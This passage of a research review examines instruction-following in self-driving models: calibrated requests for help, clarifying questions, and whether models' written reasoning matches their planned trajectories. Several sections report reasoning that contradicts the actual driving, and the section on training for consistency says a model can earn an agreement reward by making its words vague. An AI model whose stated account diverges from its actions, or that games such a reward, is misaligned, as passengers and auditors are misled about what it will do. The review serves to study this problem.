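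The guarantee holds on average, and only if new instructions are *exchangeable* with the calibration set. Roughly, this means that if the old and new instructions were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the statistics which were which. The formula counts how many errors scored low in the calibration set. If a new kind of instruction produces more errors with low scores, that count is too low. For example, motorway commands from a company's engineers would be a poor basis for a guarantee about tourists' commands in a city centre.

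Wang and colleagues tested this by calibrating the cut-off on STL instructions of one difficulty and applying it to instructions of another. With a 10% risk budget, a cut-off calibrated on the hardest instructions gave a joint risk of 15.1% on medium ones. They also tried a filter that rejects instructions whose wording is unlike a reference set. It cut the risk from 12.3% to 7.6% when they applied a cut-off calibrated on medium instructions to the hardest ones, but left the 15.1% risk unchanged. The change of difficulty explains only part of the excess over the budget, because the risk was also 12.5% and 13.7% in two settings where the difficulty matched.

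A filter that checks only the wording of an instruction to a car can miss problems that depend on the street. "Pull over by the white van" is an ordinary sentence, but the street may have three white vans and a cycle lane.

### Calibrated requests for help

A system can ask for help instead of declining. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for determining when a robot is unsure enough to need a person, and many later systems follow its approach. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes up to four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then assigns a probability to each option.

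KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a relative of conformal risk control, to turn these probabilities into a shortlist. It uses 400 examples with known answers to set how probable an option must be to make the shortlist, so that the shortlist contains the right action at least, say, 85% of the time. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

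In trials with a real kitchen robot, where the target was a correct plan 85% of the time, the plan was correct 87% of the time, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. The robot needed help in 67% of trials. It completed the task in only 76% because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A weaker language model, tested without the robot, still reached the target but asked for help 86% of the time. The guarantee therefore does not depend on a good model, but a poor one would ask passengers for help more often.

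It does depend on two other assumptions: that the text the model receives describes the scene fully and correctly, and that the person gives the right answer. If the robot's camera misses the metal bowl, the text will mention only one bowl, and the model will not detect the ambiguity.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to temporal logic. Its system builds a formula one piece at a time. At each step, it prompts GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and keeps the answers that appear often enough. If more than one remains, it consults a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that both models support. If several still remain, it asks the user.

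With a target of 95% correct translations, the system asked the user for help on 30% of instructions without the second model and on none with it.

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery and transport tasks, then tested it on similar tasks and on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions.

| Target | Correct, similar tasks | Needed the user | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Needed the user |
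|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On similar tasks, the system came very close to each target or exceeded it. On unfamiliar ones, at the 95% target, errors rose from about 6% to about 20%, while the share of instructions that led to a question rose by only 3.5 percentage points. In most of these errors, at least one model's shortlist lacked the right answer, and the software had no way to detect when a task was beyond its ability.

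The questions would not suit a passenger, because answering them means choosing the next operator or symbol in a formula, which most people cannot do reliably. A car would have to put the choice into ordinary words, and that paraphrase could again be misleading.

Calibration also depends on how someone interprets ambiguous sentences. For example, an instruction telling a robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" making a delivery can reasonably be translated into two formulas with different meanings, and Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one as correct. In a robotaxi, the user would almost never be the person who supplied the calibration examples, and Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that performance may suffer if the two read such sentences differently.

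### Questions that the car never asks

Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens (2021), in *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car*, studied clarifying questions for driving commands using the Talk2Car street images. In one version of their system, four models each pick an object. If all four agree, the car proceeds without asking. Otherwise, it highlights the candidates on a touchscreen and can also ask in words, "Do you mean … or …?"

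Their results on the validation images work out as follows for every 1,000 commands.

| | Commands | Right object chosen or offered | Right object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree, no question | 562 | 457 | 105 |
| Models disagree, car asks | 438 | 323 | 115 |

If passengers always recognise the right object when the car offers it, the system succeeds 78% of the time, about nine percentage points more than without questions. In 105 of the 220 remaining failures, all four models choose the same wrong object. Deruyttere and colleagues call these cases unrecoverable because the car never gives the passenger a chance to object. In the other 115, the car asks a question but offers only wrong answers. A passenger could still say "neither" if the interface allowed it.

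Removing the limit of five candidate objects could raise the success rate to 93%, but Deruyttere and colleagues judged that so many choices would overwhelm a passenger.

The spoken question can also fail to distinguish the candidates. With the four-model system, the best question writers gave every candidate the same description in 22% to 25% of images, so a passenger might hear "Do you mean the first car on the right, or the first car on the right?" The touchscreen solves this problem for passengers who can see it.

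These models are old. Liao and colleagues' 2025 system finds the right object 76.6% of the time without asking anything, nearly as often as the 2021 system could with a passenger's help. Better models make fewer errors, but they may also give the same wrong answer more often, so a larger share of the remaining errors could go undetected.

More recent robots also ask only when they detect a problem. In *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), the planning model produces a special marker when it classifies an instruction as ambiguous. The robot then pauses, asks a question and adds the answer to the conversation. The robot in *Take That for Me* (2025) handles requests such as "take that" for objects out of view, and asks only if it fails to identify the object. A robot that confidently identifies the wrong object will not ask. Pausing is also harder for a car in moving traffic than for a robot arm.

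*LoCar* (2026), a set of tests for in-car assistants, checks whether the assistant asks when a request lacks necessary information, instead of acting on a guess. That is a sensible standard for conversation, but the people who write the tests know which requests are incomplete, while a car on the road has to work that out for itself.

Braoui and colleagues' taxi takes the opposite approach and confirms every request, so it does not need to detect ambiguity first. But most of these questions are unnecessary, and the passenger will soon answer "yes" out of habit. A compromise would be to ask whenever an error would be dangerous, however confident the software is. The taxi would then need an answer before pulling out to overtake, but not before changing the radio station.

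Requiring the car to ask a clarifying question helps only if the right choice is among the options. For example, if a bus hides the second of two white vans from the car, it can only ask about the first.

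## Whether a driving model's words predict its driving

The automatic checks compare an instruction with a sentence or a formula. In a car run by an end-to-end model, the trajectory doesn't have to match either one, so the model could restate an instruction perfectly and still drive differently. Language models have this problem more generally. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes "potemkin understanding", in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it in a way that no person who gave the same explanation would.

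### Explaining a concept and using it

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues define a *keystone* as a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must be using the correct rule to tell valid examples of a concept from invalid ones. Keystones exist for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it can answer every keystone question correctly while using the wrong rule.

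Passengers rely on a paraphrase to judge whether a driver has understood an instruction. A taxi driver who can rephrase "pull over by the white van" can almost always carry it out, so the paraphrase is good evidence about the driving. Applying the same reasoning to an autonomous car assumes that its errors resemble a human driver's.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify 50%. They also failed about 40% of tasks that required producing or editing an example. Requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition only modestly improved predictions of later answers, so a passenger who asked one or two follow-up questions might not learn much more.

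Some models also gave inconsistent answers. Each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate query. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier output 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study had no human comparison group. Students memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in people than the theory assumes. The reply also criticises the published tables for doubling error rates so that guessing scores 1. This is fair for the classification figure, published as 0.55, but the reply also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which the study does not seem to have doubled. Its writer still accepts the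 results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

All of these models are now old. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 recent models on 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life, and scored how well they understood each situation and how well they reasoned about what it permitted. Every model scored lower on reasoning than on understanding, by 24% on average, but the drop was only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model tested. The drop is not proof of potemkin understanding, because the reasoning task may be harder. But GPT-6.1-sol's smaller drop suggests that the gap between comprehension and use shrinks as models improve.

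### Training models with and without reasoning

Developers hoped that if a driving model wrote out its reasoning before planning, its driving would follow that reasoning. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They took about 50,000 situations from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving, and had GPT-4.1 write reasoning to explain what the human driver did next. They then trained several versions of the same model, withholding different information from each. The table gives the results for three-second plans.

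| What the model used | Match with human driver (out of 100) | Simulated driving (out of 100) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, motion data and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Cameras and motion data | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion data only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Cameras and written reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The motion data describe the car's speed, recent path and route in text. Removing the written reasoning made almost no difference, and a model without cameras planned as well as one with them. Song and colleagues therefore propose that these models plan mainly from shortcuts in the motion data, and that their reasoning is a by-product with little influence on the plan. They call this the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*.

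The model without cameras scored 92, which shows a weakness of the test. A model can do well by continuing the car's current motion, so good reasoning has little chance to improve the score. The large drop without motion data is less surprising given that a picture of the road does not show how fast the car is going.

Manalu and colleagues object to the method of removing reasoning during training, because it produces a different model that learns to plan without reasoning. That model's success does not show whether a model that writes reasoning uses it. To find out, researchers have to take one trained model, keep the scene fixed and change the reasoning text.

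Song and colleagues report one such experiment, which the criticism does not mention. They replaced the decision in a fully trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and its simulated driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. This supports their hypothesis, but a score for driving quality can stay the same even if individual trajectories change. They also did not compare the replacement with a harmless rewording.

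In another test, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded path, so a car that had moved left appeared to have moved right. The planned manoeuvre reversed too. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still argued for the correct direction, but the trajectory went the other way. A passenger who heard that reasoning would have noticed nothing wrong. The fault was artificial, though a bad motion sensor might have a similar effect.

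### Editing a model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues ran the experiment they thought was missing, using four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Each model generated its reasoning for a scene. The researchers edited the text, fed it back in and had the model compute a new trajectory. They then measured the average distance between the new and original trajectories.

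Even a harmless change of wording can shift a trajectory a little. They therefore also fed back a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = (shift after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase)

If a paraphrase shifts the path by 0.2 metres and a reversed decision shifts it by 0.8, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6.

To judge whether an effect is large, the researchers blanked the model's cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, the average shift was 3.28 metres. Rewriting the decision in the model's reasoning had an effect of 0.64 metres, or 19% of the blank-camera shift. The table expresses every effect as a percentage of that shift.

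| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace the text with dots | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision to be wrong | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA reacts much more to missing text than to wrong text, and Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern on a second set of scenes. ORION's planner receives an internal signal instead of the written words, so editing the words predictably has little effect. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one of the four that responds consistently to the content of its reasoning, though its cameras matter about five times as much as that reasoning. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* also reports that editing Alpamayo's reasoning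 trace changes its trajectory.

These figures are average distances, so they do not show how often an edit changed the manoeuvre. An average of 0.64 metres could come from a small shift in every scene or a large one in a few. Ignoring the text can also be safer, for example when the edited reasoning calls for a move to the right and the cameras show a truck there. Weak dependence on the text is therefore not necessarily a driving fault, but it makes the text a poor guide to what the car will do.

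In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried more extreme contradictions in one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five other accounts in turn. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described a red light that required immediate braking. The other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right, respectively.

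Alpamayo-1.5 produced nearly the same trajectory for all five accounts when camera images were available, and so did a research model called OpenREAD. When Chembu and colleagues hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories began to differ, and they differed more when the car's motion history was hidden as well. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories stayed nearly the same throughout. This result comes from only one scene, so it is weak evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the shifts that Manalu and colleagues found for the same model across 349 driving events. Both results could be right if the model's reasoning affects its driving in some situations but not on an open road with a green light.

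### Whether the car goes the way the text says

It would be enough for a passenger if a model's words reliably matched its driving, even if they didn't cause it. Manalu and colleagues tested for this match using unedited outputs. They selected the scenes in which a model's reasoning gave a definite direction, left or right, then checked which side its planned trajectory ended on.

| Model | Scenes in which the directions matched | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
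|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA also matched in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) from the second dataset. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance.

The test may understate how well Alpamayo's reasoning matches its driving. The reasoning often describes small movements, such as nudging right to get past a stopped truck. If the car then steers back, or the road bends left, the trajectory can end on the left even though the car did what the text described. This probably explains some of the mismatches. Still, a passenger who knew that one of these models had written "left" would have learned almost nothing about where the car would be a few seconds later.

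AutoVLA's result is good evidence that a model's words can predict its driving, yet the model's driving hardly changes when someone rewrites the decision in its text. A likely explanation is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction with each scene. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the trajectory can both follow it without either affecting the other.

A shared cause of this kind would be enough for a passenger to predict the model's driving from its words, as long as both depend on the instruction in the same way. The words and the driving could differ in few ways after "Turn left", but in more ways after "Pull over by the white van", because the model also has to choose a van.

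### Measuring coherence in unusual situations

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared words and trajectories in more detail. They argue that ordinary driving is a poor test because continuing along a lane is consistent with almost any reasoning. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, therefore consists of 1,000 nine-second recordings of less common situations in south-west Germany, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres per hour.

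Their measure of reasoning-action coherence works as follows:

1. Software divides the planned five seconds into the first three and the last two. Fixed rules label the steering and the acceleration in each part, which gives four actions.
2. A small language model turns the matching piece of reasoning into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software compares this embedding with a reference embedding for each possible action and picks the closest.
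4. The coherence score is the share of the four actions that match. A scenario is *fully coherent* if all four do.

In symbols, step 3 chooses the action

ŷ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

where z is the embedding of the reasoning, μ_c is the reference for action c, and cos is a standard measure of similarity. In one of their examples, the reasoning says to slow down and steer slightly left past a closure, but the trajectory keeps its speed and goes straight on. Neither action matches.

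Wagner and colleagues also score the driving plan from 0 to 10. A plan like the human expert's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, a reasonable path that does not follow the instruction gets 4, and a crash gets 0. Uncomfortable driving loses points.

| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Matching actions | Driving plan (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 |
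| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 77% | 4.40 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 |

Depending on the model, at least one action disagreed with the model's words in 50% to 97% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2 made the best plans but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenarios. When the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, they were fully coherent in 21% to 42% of scenarios, similar to their results in English.

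The full-coherence figures are lower than the individual match rates because all four actions must match. If each of Alpamayo 2's actions matched 56% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only about 10% of scenarios. A passenger would usually care about one action, such as whether the car is going to stop, so the individual match rates in the middle column are the better guide. They are still discouraging, since nearly half of Alpamayo 2's individual actions don't match.

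Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. The classifier is good at recognising reworded actions, with an average score of 0.95 in tests across three languages. But when Wagner and colleagues also accepted its second choice, Alpamayo 2's matches rose from 56% to 67%, so some of the mismatches were near misses. Alpamayo's reasoning is also often a single sentence, and the model may have lost points for what it left out, such as omitting steering from a sentence about slowing for a red light.

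AutoVLA's 59% is much lower than its 93% in the left-or-right test. The two figures are compatible because the earlier test covered only scenes in which the model committed to a direction, while this one also covers speed and uses rarer situations.

OneVL is the clearest example that a model's words can be coherent with its driving without causing it. It computes its trajectory from internal reasoning before a separate component writes the text, so the text cannot affect the driving. Yet OneVL is the most coherent of the four models built for driving.

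Wagner and colleagues removed the models' reasoning to test how much it influenced their driving plans. The plans of Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA improved slightly, by between 0.04 and 0.16 points, while OneVL's got slightly worse without its internal reasoning. They also raised the randomness of the Alpamayo models' reasoning until the text became nonsense. The driving plans got only moderately worse, so a passenger reading the text would have been more alarmed than the planning justified.

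### When the stated action is the better one

A mismatch alone does not show whether the words or the driving are at fault. Wagner and colleagues therefore extracted the actions from each model's reasoning and executed them. They used a *kinematic model*, a simple calculation of how a car moves for a given speed and steering angle. Theirs was a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its standard form, the car's heading changes at the rate

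(v / L) × tan δ

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle. The axles of their research vehicle are 3.21 metres apart, so at 10 metres per second a steering angle of 2 degrees turns the car by about 6 degrees each second. Each phrase, such as "steer slightly left", has a fixed strength, with separate values for speeds below and above 60 kilometres per hour.

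This improved the plans of eight of the ten models. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.90. Among disagreements that had a winner, the stated actions were better in 86% of cases for AutoVLA, 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 80% for OneVL. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason adequately about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into a trajectory. If so, the reasoning is more useful to an auditor than earlier studies suggested, because it often contains a better plan than the one the car would carry out.

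The improvement may not be entirely due to better reasoning. Wagner and colleagues tuned the kinematic model, which carries out the decisions, on 500 scenarios from their own dataset, while the driving models had no training on that dataset. AutoVLA's trajectories were also 22 metres away from the expert's on average, so almost any sensible path would have been an improvement.

A good plan in the model's text is of little use to a passenger if the car follows a worse one. It could even do harm, because the passenger would hear the plan and relax.

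Executing the stated action removes that danger because the words and the driving then come from the same source, so the text can no longer be an echo. This change in effect turns an end-to-end model into a label design. After it, between 88% and 100% of actions matched.

It also brings back the limits of a label design. The vocabulary covers steering and acceleration but has no way to refer to a van or a kerb. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when put into this vocabulary and executed. The two best planners also got worse. Alpamayo 2 fell from 5.06 to 4.69, and its stated actions won only 38% of disagreements, so departing from them seems to improve its driving. But 4.69 is still higher than the score of any other developer's model, with or without the kinematic model. A designer might reasonably accept the 0.37-point loss to get a car that does what its text describes.

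### Training for consistency

Developers can also reward a model for matching its words and its trajectory. Chembu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA did this for Alpamayo. After learning from examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, where it receives separate scores for the quality of its reasoning, the agreement between reasoning and trajectory, and the trajectory itself. The agreement score was necessary because, in NVIDIA's own tests, rewarding good reasoning alone made the trajectories worse.

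Manalu and colleagues compared two versions of the model with the same architecture. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Inserting a decision from another scene had an effect of 2% on Alpamayo-R1 and 14% on Alpamayo-1.5, and negating the decision had an effect of 3% and 18%, respectively. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have made the trajectory depend more on the content of the text. However, the training rewarded several things at once, so the agreement score may not explain the whole increase.

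The stronger connection did not make the words a better guide to direction. The stated and planned directions matched in 49% of scenes before reinforcement learning and 46% after it. The newer Alpamayo 2 also did not improve on Alpamayo 1.5 in the tests by Wagner and colleagues. One possible reason is that a reward for agreement can only be as precise as the software that checks it. If that software looks mainly at whether the car speeds up or slows down, a wrong "left" will reduce the reward only slightly. A model can also earn the reward by changing its words to match its driving, which is easiest when the words are vague.

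Song and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and found that it did not connect the reasoning to the plan. But they rewarded the model for the right position, speed and output format, not for agreement between its reasoning and its trajectory. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about training that rewards such agreement.

Rewarding a model when its reasoning agrees with its driving might weaken its grasp of cause and effect. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models causal questions about traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with such a reward, answered 36.9% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason2, a general-purpose relative of the model it was built from, answered 70.6% correctly. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from driving, scored only 2.3 percentage points below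 its own parent model. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the agreement reward ties Alpamayo's reasoning to familiar driving patterns and penalises correct reasoning about anything else.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. The evidence comes from three models that differ in many ways, and none of them was retrained with a different reward. The score of 36.9% is below the 45.8% expected from guessing, which suggests that something besides lost knowledge is involved. Answers that the paper's software could not read were counted as wrong, which may have hurt a model trained to write short driving explanations.

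### How a trace differs from a confirmation

None of these studies tested a paraphrase check, in which the model restates a passenger's request. Their models only explained traffic scenes. A restatement might predict the driving better than a reasoning trace does, because the instruction would influence both the words and the trajectory, as seems to happen with AutoVLA. It might also predict the driving less well, because the model could just be repeating the passenger's words.

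Chembu and colleagues came closest to testing instructions. They changed the premise in the prompt, for example by saying that the light had been red when the cameras showed green, and checked whether the planned trajectory changed accordingly. Across about 1,000 such cases, ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same 99% of the time. Another model, ImpromptuVLA, answered 69% of the benchmark's questions correctly but adapted its trajectory properly in only 15% of cases. WiseAD adapted its trajectory in 49% of cases, the best result of any model, although it answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

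Whether an answer was correct was therefore a poor sign of whether the driving was. Passengers would rarely make such strange requests, though. About four in five of these prompts were requests to replan a past moment under different conditions, which a car never has to do on the road. The cameras also still showed the real scene, and it is sensible for a car to rely on its cameras over a sentence about an imaginary red light. An ordinary request, such as pulling over by a white van, does not contradict anything the cameras show.

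The plans in these studies cover only three to about six seconds, and the reasoning describes the same period. But a passenger who confirms "I'll pull over after the junction" is relying on a statement about something that may happen half a minute later, after the car has replaced its plan many times. Each new plan could correct an earlier mismatch between the words and the driving or introduce one. Recordings cannot show which is more common, because the recorded car follows its original path whatever the model plans.

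Wagner and colleagues compared their scoring method with full simulation, where the car's plan affects what happens next. The correlation was 0.59, so their scores account for only about a third of the variation in simulated driving. Song and colleagues let a simulated car follow its plans, but the other road users did not react to it. On a real street, the driver behind reacts when a car slows down without warning, and the car's next plan must account for that reaction.

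## Trials of language-directed driving in simulation and on the road

Several research groups have given driving systems instructions and recorded what the car did or what path it planned. Their success rates range from about 5% to 97%, largely because the groups define success differently. The trials also test whether different wordings of the same instruction produce the same driving, which the paraphrase check depends on. If they don't, a passenger who agrees to a paraphrase has learned little about what the car will do.

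### Scoring against a human driver

Early work on language and driving did not test whether a car obeyed commands. Talk2Car, published in 2019, tests only whether a model can find the object that a command mentions. The same year, in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues trained a model to adjust its speed and steering to written advice such as "drive slow in a school zone". They distinguished advice from explicit commands, which they thought could cause problems if the passenger was not paying full attention to the road.

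To obtain the advice, the researchers showed people 5,675 short clips of human driving and asked what the driver was doing. They then turned the descriptions into orders, so that "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection". They scored the model by how far its speed and steering differed from the human driver's. Advice about what to do cut the median steering error from 3.92 to 3.53 degrees, but the median speed error rose from 3.98 to 4.25 kilometres per hour.

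Much later work shares a weakness of this method. People write the instructions after watching a turn, but the model could often have predicted that turn from the road and the car's recent motion alone. A path close to the human driver's is therefore poor evidence that the model used the instruction.

### Instructions added to recorded drives

The doScenes dataset also adds instructions afterwards. Annotators watched clips of driving in Boston and Singapore and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to produce the motion they saw. *Vision and Language* and its companion study on passenger instructions both report an experiment that put these instructions into the prompt of OpenEMMA, an open driving system that plans ten steps ahead. The score was the average distance between the planned positions ŷₜ and the human driver's positions yₜ over T steps:

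error = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

Many of the 849 scenes had instructions from several annotators, so the results cover the best, average and worst instruction for each scene.

| | No instruction | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6,201 m | 10.0 m | 78.5 m | 151.4 m |
| Without the most extreme errors | 2.88 m | 2.73 m | 2.93 m | 3.11 m |

With all scenes included, an average instruction cut the error by 98.7%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from about twenty scenes in which the uninstructed model's error must have averaged more than 200 kilometres. No car could drive such a path, so the model's output had broken down in these scenes, and a simple plausibility check would probably have removed the faulty paths. These failures often occurred when the car should have stayed still, and an instruction to wait seems to have made the model's output more stable.

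Instructions also corrected some realistic errors. In one scene, the uninstructed model planned a path through a crossing that pedestrians were using. When told to stop at the kerb before the crossing, it planned a stop. In another, the instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green" corrected a planned left turn into oncoming traffic. But *Vision and Language* also warns that a planner that gives too much weight to "stop" or "wait" may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

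With the extreme errors excluded, instructions slightly increased the average error. Instructions that referred to nothing in the scene raised it from 3.01 to 3.40 metres. Instructions of up to four words raised it from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while those of nine to twelve words lowered it slightly, from 2.92 to 2.89. This is discouraging for a voice interface, because passengers are likely to give short instructions.

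*Vision and Language* concludes that different phrasings of the same intended action can lead to materially different trajectories, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The annotators wrote independently, so two instructions for one clip could differ in content as well as wording. The model's output can also vary between runs with the same prompt, so the best and worst of several runs would differ even if wording had no effect. The published figures do not separate this variation from the effect of wording.

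### Asking for the opposite

A better test keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built training data this way in *SimLingo*. Their software takes one moment from a simulated drive, calculates several possible futures for the car, such as changing lane, speeding up or heading for a traffic cone, and pairs each with an instruction. Because the scene is the same each time, the model has to use the instruction to choose a path. Some instructions are dangerous, including orders to crash into things, but the model only predicts the path and never drives it. Renz and colleagues call this task Action Dreaming.

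A flag in SimLingo's prompt determines whether the model should follow every instruction (flag on) or reject unsafe ones (flag off). The same instruction can therefore produce a swerve or a refusal, depending on a setting that a passenger would not see.

Later work has extended both training and testing. *Vega* (2026) trains a model on a large set of drives with written instructions to generate both actions and images of the expected future. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding test, pairing two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, such as turning left and going straight, and running each from the same starting scene. A car that always turns left would complete half of the individual instructions in such a test but none of the pairs.

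The main test has 64 pairs in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with three wordings of every instruction, for a total of 384 runs per system. A controller with access to information hidden from the models completed every instruction, so all of them were possible. The last two columns use looser criteria for success.

| System | Runs completed (of 384) | Pairs completed (of 192) | Runs, looser criteria | Pairs, looser criteria |
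|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 | 29% | 18% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 | 42% | 31% |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 0 | 16% | 3% |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 | 25% | 4% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 1 | 0 | 20% | 6% |

The six systems completed 118 of 2,304 runs, or about 5%. For 110 of those 118 successes, the same system failed when given the opposite instruction, so many of them may be things the car would have done without being asked.

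The 5% figure reflects strict criteria and many tasks that went well beyond ordinary requests, so it does not estimate how often a robotaxi built to take instructions would fail. Under the strict criteria, a car told to park in a named space has to be inside the space, point the right way and stay there for a set time. On the looser criteria, SimLingo completed more than a third of the pairs. All 504 runs that involved ordered stops, fallback plans or a return to a remembered place failed.

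The results are much stronger evidence that good driving scores do not measure obedience. In a second test on reconstructions of real streets, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for driving, yet it completed none of 30 pairs of instructions. It kept its lane both when told to do so and when told to move left. Across eight systems, SimLingo completed the only pair on these streets, driving at 3 to 7 kilometres per hour and then at 8 to 12 as requested. Other scoring schemes are also lenient about disobedience. KITScenes LongTail, for example, gives 4 points out of 10 to a reasonable path that neglects the instruction.

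### A real passenger at real junctions

Instructions written after a drive may not resemble what passengers say. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) recorded only one passenger, in one city, who gave a human driver 135 spoken instructions over 62 minutes. For the 87 manoeuvres that Google Maps also announced, the app named the road 93% of the time, while the passenger did so 1% of the time. The passenger never gave a distance, but used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres.

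Words like "here" are a particular problem for a paraphrase check, because the car moves while it is asking "You'd like me to turn right here?" and "here" then refers to a different place.

The researchers then tested four driving models on the recordings, with and without the passenger's words. Alpamayo 1.5 had an average error of 1.89 metres with the instruction and 1.86 metres without it. Alpamayo 2 Super correctly predicted about nine in ten of the turns, but its error barely changed without the instruction, probably because the car's approach to a junction already indicates which way it will turn.

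On a separate set of drives, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer froze the recording shortly before the stop line and asked each model for the legal manoeuvres that the driver had not chosen. They used 321 approaches to 117 junctions. For each model, they also calculated

gain = accuracy with the instruction − accuracy without it

where the second term scores the model's uninstructed prediction against the same requested manoeuvre. The gain removes successes that would have happened anyway.

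| Model | Accuracy at 15 m (gain) | Accuracy at 5 m (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% (+2) | 27% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, extra training | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command label | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) |

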